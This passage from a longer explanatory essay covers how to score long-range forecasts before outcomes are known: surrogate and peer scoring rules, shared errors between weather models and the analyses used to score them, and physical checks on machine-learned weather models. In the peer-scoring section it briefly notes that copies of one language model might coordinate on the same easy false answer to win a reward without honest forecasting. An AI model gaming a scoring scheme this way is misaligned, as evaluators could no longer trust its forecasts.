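A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because the assumed emissions were wrong. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues compared projected and observed warming per unit of forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from a forcing of 1.5 watts per square meter, and the world warmed by 0.6°C under a forcing of 1.0. The projection would be 50% too high, but the model's response, 0.6°C per watt per square meter,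 would be right. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations. The best-known example is James Hansen's middle scenario from 1988, which overestimated warming by about 50%, largely because some greenhouse gases increased less than the scenario assumed.

This is encouraging for forecasts based on well-understood physics, though all 17 projections were tested on the same warming planet, so the results are far from independent. The method could also help with the reservoir. If the adviser records the water demand and rainfall it assumes, evaluators can later find out whether a bad forecast came from those assumptions or from its reasoning about the reservoir. It has to record them at the start, because otherwise it could attribute any failure to an assumption chosen afterwards. Whichever caused the error, a water authority that acted on the original forecast would still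 have been misled.

Political forecasts have a less encouraging record. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts covered two kinds of rare change, countries acquiring nuclear weapons and borders moving. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where specialists had no advantage at short range. A short-range advantage for specialists may therefore be a sign that a topic is predictable further ahead, but two topics are too few to establish this.

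In the more recent Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, as well as some nearer events. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. But they had disagreed widely about the long term, with the median expert putting the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster putting it at 1%. Their near-term scores give little reason to prefer either figure.

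None of these records measures how well a language model's short-range skill predicts its long-range skill. Suppose the correlation between the two across systems is 0.3, and the water authority hires whichever of ten advisers is best at short-range questions. That adviser would typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above average at short range, but only about 0.5 above average at long range. To have even an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, a study would need accurate records at both ranges from about 85 systems that differ enough to count as independent.

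## Scoring against a substitute for the outcome

An evaluator can get results sooner by scoring forecasts against a substitute for the outcome, such as an early sign of it or other people's forecasts. Weather services use substitutes every day, because measurements cover only part of the atmosphere.

### When a model helps produce the observations

Weather centers often score global forecasts against an analysis. A center makes an analysis by adjusting a short forecast from its own model toward the latest measurements. Where measurements are sparse, the analysis stays close to the model's forecast. If the model is always too warm over a mountain range with no stations, the analysis will probably be too warm there too, and the score won't reveal the error.

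Let e be the error of a forecast and u the error of the analysis. The expected squared difference between the two is

E(e − u)² = E(e²) + E(u²) − 2E(eu).

The last term lowers the measured error when the forecast and the analysis tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the true root mean square error is 1.0°C for a center's own model, 0.9°C for a rival model, and 0.5°C for the analysis. If the errors of the center's model have a correlation of 0.6 with those of the analysis, and the rival's errors have none, the measured error is 0.81°C for the center's model and 1.03°C for the rival, so the worse model appears clearly better.

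A machine-learned model can gain the same advantage by copying biases from the analysis it trained on. Loveday and Hertneky point out, for example, that ERA5 is too dry over the United States. *MAUSAM* (2025), a test of AI models during the South Asian monsoon, found errors 15% to 45% higher when the models were checked against 458 Indian weather stations than against ERA5, which most of them had trained on. Part of that gap would exist even without shared bias, because a station measures one spot while a model predicts an average over a much larger area.

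Changing the dataset used for scoring gives clearer evidence. Wessel and colleagues tested a version of GenCast trained on ERA5. For heat extremes in 2020, it clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5, but did worst of all the models when scored against the operational analysis. Conversely, the versions of Google's models trained further on the operational analysis lost most of their advantage in mountainous areas when scored against ERA5.

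### AICON's two results

Germany's weather service made both kinds of comparison for AICON, the machine-learned model it put into full operation in March 2026. AICON learned from a reanalysis made with ICON, the service's physics-based model, and both models start their forecasts from ICON's analysis. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *AICON*, report these results for May and June 2026:

| Observations | AICON's improvement over ICON in upper-air wind, temperature and humidity |
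|---|---|
| ICON's analysis | 20% or more |
| Weather balloons | About 10%, and negative at some heights and in some regions |

Scores near the surface barely changed. Göcke and colleagues attribute the difference higher up to interpolation, though half of AICON's upper-air advantage could instead have come from sharing the errors of ICON's analysis. Balloons report at standard pressure levels, and AICON has only 13 of ICON's many vertical levels, so estimating the values in between adds more error to AICON's forecasts. For temperature, the difference was largest in the upper troposphere, where AICON's levels may be furthest from the standard ones. The researchers therefore recommend scoring against the analysis when models have different numbers of levels. However, interpolation error matters as much as any other error to someone who needs the wind at a height between AICON's levels.

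Measurement error can also shrink a percentage improvement. If the two models' mean squared errors are 1.00 and 0.64 against the analysis, AICON's root mean square error is 20% lower. If error in the balloon measurements adds 1.00 to both, they become 2.00 and 1.64, and the improvement falls to 9%. Adding the same amount to both can't turn an advantage into a disadvantage, so the negative results must have another cause, such as interpolation, shared errors or chance. This comparison can't separate those causes because both models are closely tied to ICON's analysis.

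### Reducing dependence on one model

The most direct remedy is to score forecasts against measurements the model hasn't learned from. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) does this for Google's latest model, scoring its temperature, humidity and wind forecasts at weather stations left out of its training. Stations are sparse over oceans and polar regions, though, so evaluators still need an analysis there.

Evaluators can also repeat the comparison with a second dataset, as *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* did with ERA5 and the operational analysis. A ranking that holds with both datasets is more convincing, but ECMWF produced them partly with its physics-based model, so they may share some errors.

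A third remedy is to subtract the mean squared measurement error from the forecast's measured mean squared error. This works if the measurement error is independent of the forecast error, because the two mean squared errors then add. For example, if a model's root mean square error is 1.5°C against thermometers with a typical error of 0.5°C, its own error is √(2.25 − 0.25), or 1.41°C. A similar correction for yes-or-no events also works with signals that arrive years before the outcome.

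### Correcting for a signal that is sometimes wrong

Suppose the reservoir's level two years after the forecast is a rough signal of whether it will run low within ten years. Let e₁ be the probability of a negative signal when the reservoir will run low, and e₀ the probability of a positive signal when it won't. The water authority could estimate both from the histories of comparable reservoirs.

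Scoring forecasts against the signal as if it were the outcome would reward forecasters for predicting the signal instead of the event. Errors in recording outcomes have a similar effect. If the signal is wrong 20% of the time both when the event happens and when it doesn't, a forecaster who believes the event has a 90% chance would get the best expected Brier score by reporting 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2).

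Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, correct this. Let S₁ be the forecast's ordinary score if the event happens and S₀ its score if it doesn't. The corrected scores, R₁ for a positive signal and R₀ for a negative one, should average to the right value in each case:

(1 − e₁)R₁ + e₁R₀ = S₁

e₀R₁ + (1 − e₀)R₀ = S₀.

Solving these two equations gives

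R₁ = [(1 − e₀)S₁ − e₁S₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

R₀ = [(1 − e₁)S₀ − e₀S₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

This surrogate scoring rule works with any proper score. For the Brier score, it is the same as a correction for observation error that Christopher Ferro published in 2017. With a forecast of 90%, S₁ is 0.01 and S₀ is 0.81. If both error rates are 20%, R₁ = (0.8 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.81) / 0.6 = −0.257, and R₀ = 1.077.

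| | Chance of scoring −0.257 | Chance of scoring 1.077 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event will happen | 80% | 20% | 0.01 |
| The event won't happen | 20% | 80% | 0.81 |

The averages are exactly the true Brier scores, but the individual scores are much noisier. If events forecast at 90% happen 90% of the time, the variance of a single score is about six times that of the ordinary Brier score. The authority would therefore need about six times as many cases for the same precision, which may be worthwhile if it saves eight years. With error rates of 40%, the authority would need about 68 times as many. If the two error rates add up to 100%, the signal contains no information, and the formula divides by zero.

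### When the correction fails

The correction depends on the error rates being right. The table shows which report has the best expected score for a forecaster who believes the probability is 90%, when the authority assumes that both error rates are 20%.

| Actual error rates | Best report |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 30% | 77% |

An evaluator who overestimates the error rates rewards exaggeration, and one who underestimates them rewards excessive caution.

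The method fails if the signal's errors depend on the forecast, even when the error rates used are correct. Suppose an adviser gives every reservoir either a 10% or a 90% chance of running low, and is on the wrong side of 50% for a fifth of the reservoirs that will run low and a fifth of those that won't. The adviser's true Brier score is 0.17. If the signal comes from a model that tends to make the same mistakes, it may agree with the adviser every time. The adviser would then score −0.257 on every reservoir, which is better than the average of 0 that a forecaster with perfect foresight would get.

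Weather data can violate this condition too. When the true temperature is close to a record, a small measurement error can change whether it counts as one, and good forecasts tend to be uncertain in those cases. Wessel and colleagues therefore used a later version of Ferro's correction that lets the error rates vary with the forecast. With this version, the AI ensembles beat the physics-based one on heat extremes whether the researchers treated ERA5 or the operational analysis as the truth. This strengthens their earlier result, though the correction can't remove errors that both datasets share.

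### Scoring forecasters against one another

Some questions have no early signal with known error rates. The evaluator can then use other forecasters as the substitute. In proxy scoring, a forecaster's score depends on the distance from a combination of forecasts, such as their mean. Suppose the true probability is q, a forecaster reports p, and the mean m of the other forecasts is right on average. If m varies independently of p,

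E(p − m)² = (p − q)² + var(m),

so the forecaster closest to the true probability gets the best expected score. If the group is biased, the best score goes to someone who shares its bias.

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters with strong records form two separate groups, and each person tries to predict the other group's median forecast. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) argues that forecasters who expect the other group to be careful and accurate do best by reporting their own best estimates.

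But forecasters who agree on a careless answer score just as well as those who agree on a careful one. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, where thorough research would suggest 500 million. If all three answer zero, none of them can improve their score by changing only their own answer. Karger and colleagues argue that this won't happen if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard.

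Forecasters also have little reason to use information that the other group lacks. The proposed solution is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure report, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%.

### What the experiments found

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups, who could win prizes for accuracy, for matching a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. The panel also made forecasts. Errors are given in standard deviations relative to the lottery group's average, and lower is better.

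| Group | Median error of central forecasts | Median error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For central forecasts, the two prize groups were almost equally accurate (p = 0.40), and both beat the lottery group. Across all five percentiles, the group rewarded for accuracy did better (p = 0.03). This is hard to interpret because the measure isn't proper. It sums the squared distance from each percentile to the outcome, so people score worse for honestly placing their 5th and 95th percentiles far apart.

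Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that this experiment was closer to proxy scoring, because participants predicted the judgments of an expert panel instead of an equally skilled group. They may have tried to be accurate because they expected the panel to be accurate. It is less clear that the incentive would work as well among equally skilled people.

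The second experiment used reciprocal scoring itself. In August 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 with and without each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams didn't communicate, but their rankings of the policies' effects in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83.

Despite this close agreement, the teams' forecasts of total deaths were too low. Their combined median was 280,000 deaths for 2020, when nearly 379,000 were recorded, and about 110,000 for 2021, when nearly 317,000 had been recorded by late September. The policy rankings could still be right, because a forecaster can misjudge the size of an epidemic but correctly judge which measures help most. Later studies supported some of the rankings, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But the teams ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective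 single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

Organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the 20% of superforecasters who were best at this put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst 20% put it at 7%. Perhaps people who understand others' arguments also judge the risk better. But someone with an unusual view who expects others to share it will predict their forecasts badly, whether or not the view is correct.

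Lehmann reviewed more than 25 ways to reward honest answers without knowing the outcome and concluded that the evidence for them is still too sparse and weak to recommend them. In one experiment, players of a simple repeated game quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and became less truthful than players on fixed pay. Copies of a single language model might coordinate similarly without communicating, because they would tend to choose the same easy answer.

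### When AI systems are wrong together

Peer scores can still help identify good forecasters. In *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) used five such scores, including surrogate and proxy scores, to select forecasters before any outcomes were known. Across 14 sets of human forecasts, averaging only the selected people's forecasts was more accurate overall than existing ways of combining everyone's.

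That success may not carry over to a group of similar AI systems. Suppose nine of ten AI advisers were trained on the same outdated water-demand figures and give each reservoir a 10% chance of running low. The tenth has better data and gives the correct chance, 30%.

| Adviser | Squared distance from the group's median | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nine who say 10% | 0 | 0.25 |
| One who says 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 |

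The peer score ranks the only well-informed adviser last.

More sophisticated methods can fail for the same reason. Liu and Chen also show how to use one forecaster's answer as the signal for scoring another, estimating the error rates from how often two or three forecasters agree. This works only if the forecasters' errors are independent given the outcome. If three AI systems always make the same mistakes, they never disagree, and the version of the method that also estimates how often events happen would estimate their error rates as zero.

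Wessel and colleagues found that both operational AI ensembles gave much higher probabilities than the physics-based ensemble to heat records that appeared in the operational analysis but not in ERA5. Both AI ensembles had learned from the operational analysis. If ERA5 was right about those records, both raised the same false alarms, and their agreement was not evidence that the records were real.

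Evaluators can look for this problem on questions whose outcomes are already known. If two systems are each on the wrong side of 50% in a fifth of cases and their errors are independent, both should be wrong in about 4% of cases. If both are wrong in 15%, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Including people or simple statistical models in the comparison group also helps, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes as a language model.

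Checking even a few outcomes can also help. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a US defense research program to rate the credibility of about 3,000 publications in the social and behavioral sciences, with plans to repeat only about 250 of the studies. The team used surrogate scoring to reward survey answers without waiting for those results. The repeated studies can then show whether people with good surrogate scores were more accurate, although one repetition is only imperfect evidence that a claim is true. Evaluators can't check a sample of ten-year forecasts early in this way.

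### Early indicators and the test from medicine

Medical researchers face a similar delay when a treatment is meant to prevent deaths many years later. They often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumor. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for a valid one. The surrogate must predict the outcome, and once its value is known, the treatment a patient received must provide no further information about the outcome:

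P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

A surrogate can correlate with the outcome and still be a poor substitute for it. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict a higher risk of death, so doctors once prescribed drugs to suppress them. A large trial then found that patients who took some of these drugs were more likely to die than those who took a placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate but also did harm that the surrogate didn't measure.

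Advice about the reservoir could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an adviser recommends filling it with groundwater. The level would be higher after two years, but less groundwater would be left for a drought in year eight. If the authority judged the advice by the two-year level, it would reward a policy that made a later shortage more likely.

Similarly, an evaluator can use an early indicator to score forecasts only if the forecast adds no information about the outcome once the indicator is known. The evaluator can then give each forecast its expected Brier score, calculated from the probability of the outcome given the indicator.

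Suppose that, historically, half of the reservoirs below 60% of capacity after two years ran low within ten years, compared with a tenth of the others. A forecast of 30% would score 0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.29 if the reservoir is below 60% after two years, and 0.13 if it isn't.

But the most useful long-range forecasts may contain information that the indicator lacks. Suppose an adviser forecasts an 80% chance of a shortage because a large factory will start drawing water in year six. If the level is above 60% after two years, the forecast scores 0.58, even though its final Brier score will be 0.04 if the reservoir runs low. The surrogate scoring rule has the same problem, because a high early level is misleading more often for reservoirs where the adviser knows a factory is coming.

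Researchers can test an indicator on past cases where both the indicator and the outcome are known. Before using it to judge policies, they need to check whether policies that improved the indicator also improved the outcome. Before using it to judge forecasters, they need to check whether past forecasts still helped to predict the outcome once the indicator was known. A new kind of policy or adviser has no such record, and an indicator that worked for previous kinds may not work for it.

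A more modest approach is to ask the adviser to forecast the indicator itself and score that forecast after two years. This needs no assumptions about later outcomes, but an adviser could do well on it and still miss the factory in year six.

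## Physical checks on machine-learned weather models

Some faults in a forecast show up before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose an adviser's ten-year projection for a reservoir includes inflow, water use, evaporation and water level. If the projection shows the reservoir gaining more water than the inflow supplies, it must be wrong somewhere. Weather forecasts have to obey similar rules. For example, air can't disappear, and winds have to fit the pressure pattern around them.

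Physics-based models obey many such rules because their developers built them in. Bröcker and colleagues point out that if one of these models breaks a built-in rule, its developers can be certain that they made a mistake in the design or the code. A machine-learned model usually has to learn the rules from its training data. Evaluators can test whether it obeys them in particular cases, but its structure doesn't guarantee that it will obey them in other cases.

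### What the checks measure

*PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, June 2026) presents a set of physical checks and applies it to five models. Each model made 366 ten-day forecasts, one from each day of 2020. HRES is physics-based, while GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi are fully machine-learned. Google's NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves physical equations for large-scale airflow and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as cloud formation.

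The simplest check is on dry air. Surface pressure pₛ divided by gravity g gives the mass of air above each square meter. Subtracting the mass of water vapor W and adding up over the globe gives the total mass of dry air,

M = Σ A (pₛ/g − W),

where A is the area of each grid cell. Kasteleyn and colleagues fitted a straight line to M over the course of each forecast. The slope should be close to zero, because the atmosphere gains and loses hardly any dry air in ten days.

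Total water and energy can change, since water evaporates and falls as rain, and energy arrives from the sun and escapes to space. For both, the check subtracts the ERA5 trend from the forecast trend. The energy total combines heat, the latent heat in water vapor, potential energy and the energy of the wind.

Another check looks for lost detail. Any map of the wind is a sum of waves of different lengths. If k waves fit around the globe, each is about 40,000/k km long, and their kinetic energy is

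E(k) = ½ Σₘ (|uₖₘ|² + |vₖₘ|²),

where uₖₘ and vₖₘ are the sizes of the waves in the eastward and northward wind, and m labels the different patterns with the same k. Dividing the forecast's E(k) by that of ERA5 shows how much energy the model keeps at each scale. The smallest scale retained is the wavelength at which this ratio drops below 50% and stays there for five values of k in a row.

The remaining checks compare one variable with another. Away from the equator and well above the ground, pressure differences push air toward low pressure, and the Earth's rotation turns it until it flows along the lines of equal pressure. In this state, called geostrophic balance, the eastward and northward winds are

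u = −(1/f) ∂Φ/∂y and v = (1/f) ∂Φ/∂x.

Here Φ is the geopotential (roughly gravity times the height at which a given pressure occurs), f is the strength of the turning effect at that latitude, and x and y are distances east and north.

Hydrostatic balance links temperature to height. Warm air takes up more room, so the layer between two pressures is thicker when it is warmer:

Φ₅₀₀ − Φ₈₅₀ = R T ln(850/500),

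where R is the gas constant for air and T is the layer's average temperature in kelvins, slightly adjusted for moisture. At 0°C, the layer between 850 and 500 hPa is about 4,240 m thick, and each extra degree adds about 16 m. A model that warms the layer by a degree without thickening it has broken the balance.

### Matching nature instead of zero

The real atmosphere is never perfectly balanced. Winds depart from geostrophic balance in storms and fronts, for example, so a forecast with no imbalance would be unrealistic. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) combines four balance checks into a score from 0 to 1. ERA5 scores only about 0.55, while Pangu-Weather stays at about 0.63 for 15 days, so its forecasts are more balanced than the real atmosphere.

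Kasteleyn and colleagues therefore subtract the typical imbalance in ERA5 from the typical imbalance in the forecast. A positive result means that the forecast's variables fit together too loosely, and a negative one that they fit too neatly. These are the results after ten days:

| Check | HRES | Pangu-Weather | GraphCast | NeuralGCM | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry air drift (% per day) | +0.0003 | +0.0023 | −0.0031 | −0.0001 | – |
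| Water drift (% per day) | −0.10 | −0.27 | +0.18 | +0.02 | – |
| Energy drift (% per day) | −0.010 | −0.018 | −0.002 | +0.003 | – |
| Smallest scale retained (km) | 112 | 505 | 1,127 | 315 | 3,128 |
| Excess geostrophic imbalance (m/s) | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 28.8 |
| Excess hydrostatic imbalance (m²/s²) | −1.7 | −12.3 | −19.5 | −11.9 | −33.6 |

FuXi's winds became inconsistent with its pressure patterns, with an excess imbalance as large as the wind speed in a violent storm. It also had too much energy at the finest scales, possibly because of artificial noise. The archive of its forecasts lacks humidity, so the researchers couldn't calculate its drifts. GraphCast lost dry air while gaining water, and it lost most detail smaller than about 1,100 km. Pangu-Weather lost water vapor at a rate that would leave none after about a year. This hardly matters in a ten-day forecast but could ruin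 a long simulation.

The physics-based model, HRES, had faults too. It lost 1% of its water in ten days, and it lost more energy than GraphCast did. Physics-based models are only guaranteed to satisfy the rules that their developers chose to enforce. Kasteleyn and colleagues explain that developers tune such models mainly for accurate forecasts over days, not for closed budgets over years.

NeuralGCM has the best overall record among the models with learned parts, but its near-zero drift in the dry air check doesn't show that it conserves air, because the surface pressure used in that check came from ERA5. Its lead over the fully learned models in retained detail is better supported, because it also holds with cutoffs of 30% and 70%. NeuralGCM falls behind one of them only with a cutoff of 90%, retaining detail down to about 2,500 km after ten days, compared with 1,700 km for Pangu-Weather.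 Kasteleyn and colleagues rejected that cutoff partly because it makes NeuralGCM look worse than its known abilities, which is somewhat circular.

All the models with learned parts were clearly closer to hydrostatic balance than ERA5, which the researchers attribute to the smoothing that comes from training on squared error. Scoring the models by how close their imbalance came to zero would have rewarded that smoothing. But the researchers also say that ERA5's own imbalance comes mostly from estimating values between levels and from adding measurements, not from real air movements, so a model with less imbalance may simply lack those artifacts.

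### A ranking that reversed

Kasteleyn and colleagues also compared how quickly temperature falls with height, which affects how easily air rises to form storms. They measured the distance between each model's distribution of these rates and ERA5's. After ten days, the distance was 0.0025 for HRES, 0.0014 for NeuralGCM and 0.0012 for Pangu-Weather, so HRES, the physics-based model, appeared less realistic than the other two.

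HRES beat the learned models when the forecasts were compared with the European Centre's operational analysis instead of ERA5. It also beat them on error across the whole energy spectrum. Its error was about twice NeuralGCM's against ERA5 (0.67 and 0.32), but less than half of NeuralGCM's against the operational analysis (0.15 and 0.35). Fine-scale winds are stronger in the operational analysis than in ERA5, so HRES had appeared to create energy from nothing when compared with ERA5.

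The learned models were trained on ERA5, and HRES starts from the operational analysis, so neither dataset is neutral for comparing them. Failures that appear with both datasets are better established, such as the loss of detail in GraphCast and the drying in Pangu-Weather.

### Disturbing a model on purpose

Another way to find out what a model has learned is to disturb it and compare its response with theory. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather. They started from an average winter or late-summer atmosphere, x̄. Left alone, the model would change this state, so they subtracted that change at every step:

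x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f,

where N is one step of the model and f is any steady heating they added. Without a disturbance, x stays at x̄ forever, so everything that happens must come from the disturbance.

They expected a local disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in the model's training prevented this. Instead, its effects spread at realistic speeds in all four experiments:

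- Weak heating over the tropics, at 0.1°C a day, produced a chain of waves that reached the middle latitudes and grew over 20 days, much as in classic theoretical studies.
- A trough of low pressure over the western Pacific grew into storms with realistic fronts.
- In a third experiment, they lowered the 500 hPa surface by up to 100 m in one region but left the air still. After an hour, winds of about 5 m/s blew toward the low. Over six hours they turned clockwise until they flowed around it, close to geostrophic balance.
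- Weak lows over the tropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes if they started at least 5 hPa deep. When the researchers removed all moisture from the air, a strong low died out.

The third experiment is especially persuasive because the atmosphere almost never contains a deep low with no wind around it, so the model can't have copied the response from a similar case. The other experiments are less conclusive because storms and hurricanes are common in the training data, even if the smooth starting states are not. Hakim and Masanam also judged most of the results by eye and didn't run the same experiments on a physics-based model.

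*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) describes using AI to find small changes in the starting conditions that would strongly alter a cyclone's path. The changes grew quickly in both FuXi, a machine-learned model, and WRF, a physics-based one, so the sensitivity wasn't just a quirk of learned models.

### How fast tiny errors grow

In the real atmosphere, errors at the smallest scales grow fastest. A small error in a gust of wind can alter a thunderstorm within hours, and the error then spreads to larger weather systems. This butterfly effect limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather.

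Garg and colleagues estimated that forecast errors in ten AI models double every 33 to 37 hours. If errors of every size grew at that rate, making the starting conditions 1,000 times more accurate would extend useful forecasts by about two weeks, and each further factor of 1,000 would add two more weeks, without limit. But if smaller errors grow faster, each further improvement adds less time. For example, if the first halving of the error adds 1.5 days and each later halving adds half as much as the one before, even perfect starting conditions would add only three days.

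Researchers test for this by running a model many times from almost identical starting conditions and measuring how far the winds diverge at each scale. Pangu-Weather responded realistically to all four of Hakim and Masanam's larger disturbances, but Selz and Craig reported in 2023 that it lacked the rapid early growth of tiny errors. According to Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Selz and Craig later found a similar fault in Aurora, a Microsoft model.

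Chen and colleagues (September 2026) tested four newer models designed to produce ensembles. In all four, the differences between ensemble members moved to larger scales over time, as they should. At scales of 4,000 km and more, the spread grew about as fast as in the European Centre's physics-based ensemble.

At scales of about 400 km, NeuralGCM's ensemble started with less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's spread and remained smaller. Chen and colleagues conclude that the AI models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth in spread. But the test gives little evidence for or against this conclusion for the other three models, because their spread at this scale was already close to its maximum at the first forecast step and could grow little further.

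The study also found faults in how the machine-learned models handle energy. In the physics-based ensemble, fine-scale wind energy fell over four and a half days as energy moved to larger scales.

| Ensemble | Amount of fine-scale energy | Change over 4.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | As expected | Falls |
| NeuralGCM | Too low | Falls, but not enough |
| FourCastNet 3 | As expected | Stays about the same |
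| GenCast | As expected | Rises |
| AIFS-ENS (European Centre) | As expected | Rises |

The three fully learned models had about the right amount of energy but apparently moved it wrongly between scales, while the hybrid had the wrong amount but apparently moved it correctly. GenCast and AIFS-ENS create their ensembles with random noise that is unrelated from one place to the next, which may explain why fine-scale energy built up. All these results come from forecasts started on one day, 26 June 2021, so they need repeating on other dates.

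It isn't clear how much a missing butterfly effect matters. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether it is a feature or a bug of accurate models. In the physics-based ensemble, the uncertainty at 400 km was already at its maximum when the forecast began. Today's starting conditions are therefore too uncertain for the growth of far smaller errors to make much difference to a ten-day forecast. The missing effect would matter more to someone using an AI model to estimate how predictable the weather could ever become, because the estimate would be too optimistic.

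### Physical structure during extreme weather

Averages over the globe can hide faults in the weather people care about most. In November 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, published a test based on 820 events from 2022 to 2025: 314 heat waves, 106 cold spells, 275 periods of heavy rain and 125 tropical cyclones that reached land. For each event, it compares up to 15 physical quantities in the forecast with the same quantities in ERA5, out of 25 in total. They include the flow of moisture into a rainy area and the warmth of a cyclone's core. An error E in one of them earns a score of

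100 exp[−(E/S)²],

where S is a fixed scale for that quantity. An error half as large as S earns 78 points, and one twice as large earns 2.

FengWu, a Chinese model, came first overall with 46 points, and the other five AI models scored between 36 and 43. The US weather service's physics-based model, GFS, scored 27. But different models were best on different measures. For heavy rain, GraphCast was best on the amount of moisture in the air and FengWu on how the wind carried it. For cyclones, Aurora was best on the winds around the center and GraphCast on the warm core.

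The test measures agreement with ERA5 on the day, so a realistic heat wave in slightly the wrong place loses points. Cyclones are an exception because the test lines up the storm centers first. The low score for GFS therefore doesn't show that it breaks the laws of physics more often. GFS was also at a disadvantage because it started from its own analysis, while the AI models started from ERA5. Scoring GFS against its own analysis raised it to 30 points, but this removes only part of the disadvantage. FourCastNet 3 had the lowest score of the AI models, although Chen and colleagues found its fine-scale energy realistic. Sharp forecasts may incur the same double penalty here as under squared error.

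Like the cyclone study described earlier, the test also leaves out false alarms, because all 820 events really happened.

### Do better physics scores mean better forecasts?

Across the seven systems in ExtremePhysBench, the ranking on physics closely matched the ranking on ordinary errors in wind, temperature, humidity and height, with a correlation of 0.89. For cyclones, the correlation was 0.70. Within each model, events with smaller ordinary errors also tended to have better physics scores. Some correlation is almost inevitable because the test calculates both measures from the same forecasts and compares both with ERA5. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they first appear that physical realism and accuracy go together.

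Ordinary error measures and physics scores can still differ in individual cases. In forecasts of Tropical Cyclone Meari, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had errors within 10% of each other on all 15 ordinary measures, yet their physics scores differed by 9.5 points. Wang and colleagues picked this case to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

Physical checks are less closely tied to accuracy when they don't compare a forecast with ERA5 for the same day. Garg and colleagues ran ten AI models for 15 days from 30 start dates. FuXi and FengWu both scored close to zero on an index of energy stability, where zero means that the total energy of the wind has halved or doubled. Their errors in the height of the 500 hPa surface were still competitive at several lead times, because those errors mostly reflect the largest weather patterns. FengWu came first on another physical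 test and last on this one, but the other test covered at most seven days and this one covered 15.

A model's variables can also be realistic individually but inconsistent with each other. Atlas, a recent model from Nvidia, kept the right amount of energy at each scale, but its balance score fell to about 0.40 by day 15, below ERA5's 0.55. Garg and colleagues explain that Atlas's training rewarded realistic detail in each variable but didn't enforce the relationships between variables.

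### Passing every check and still being wrong

A model could pass every physical check and still move weather incorrectly. For example, on a planet without mountains, a model might forecast the weather perfectly except that it shifts the entire pattern an extra 2 degrees of longitude east each day. Its forecast would have exactly the same mass, water, energy and fine detail as a perfect one. Its winds would still fit its pressures, because the turning effect of the planet's rotation depends only on latitude. But after ten days, every storm at 45 degrees north would be nearly 1,600 km too far east.

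Lassen, Thomson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity Through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations*, put the argument in general terms. Let F be the true rule by which the atmosphere changes, and let each check j be a quantity Qⱼ that is zero for any rule that passes. The rules that pass all the checks in a set J are

{G : Qⱼ[G] = 0 for every j in J}.

This set contains F, but usually many other rules as well. Adding another check can only shrink the set. Unless the checks eliminate every rule except F, some of the remaining rules may still be far from it.

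Lassen and colleagues suggest also testing whether causes lead to effects in a model as they do in the atmosphere. They studied the winds around the Arctic at heights of roughly 16 to 20 km, which can influence weather below for weeks. Using ERA5 data from 46 winters, they picked 772 dates on which these winds were near normal. They searched for earlier conditions that predicted whether the winds would strengthen or weaken over the next ten days, and kept 672 combinations that held up across winters. They then checked whether three AI models produced the same average change after the same conditions.

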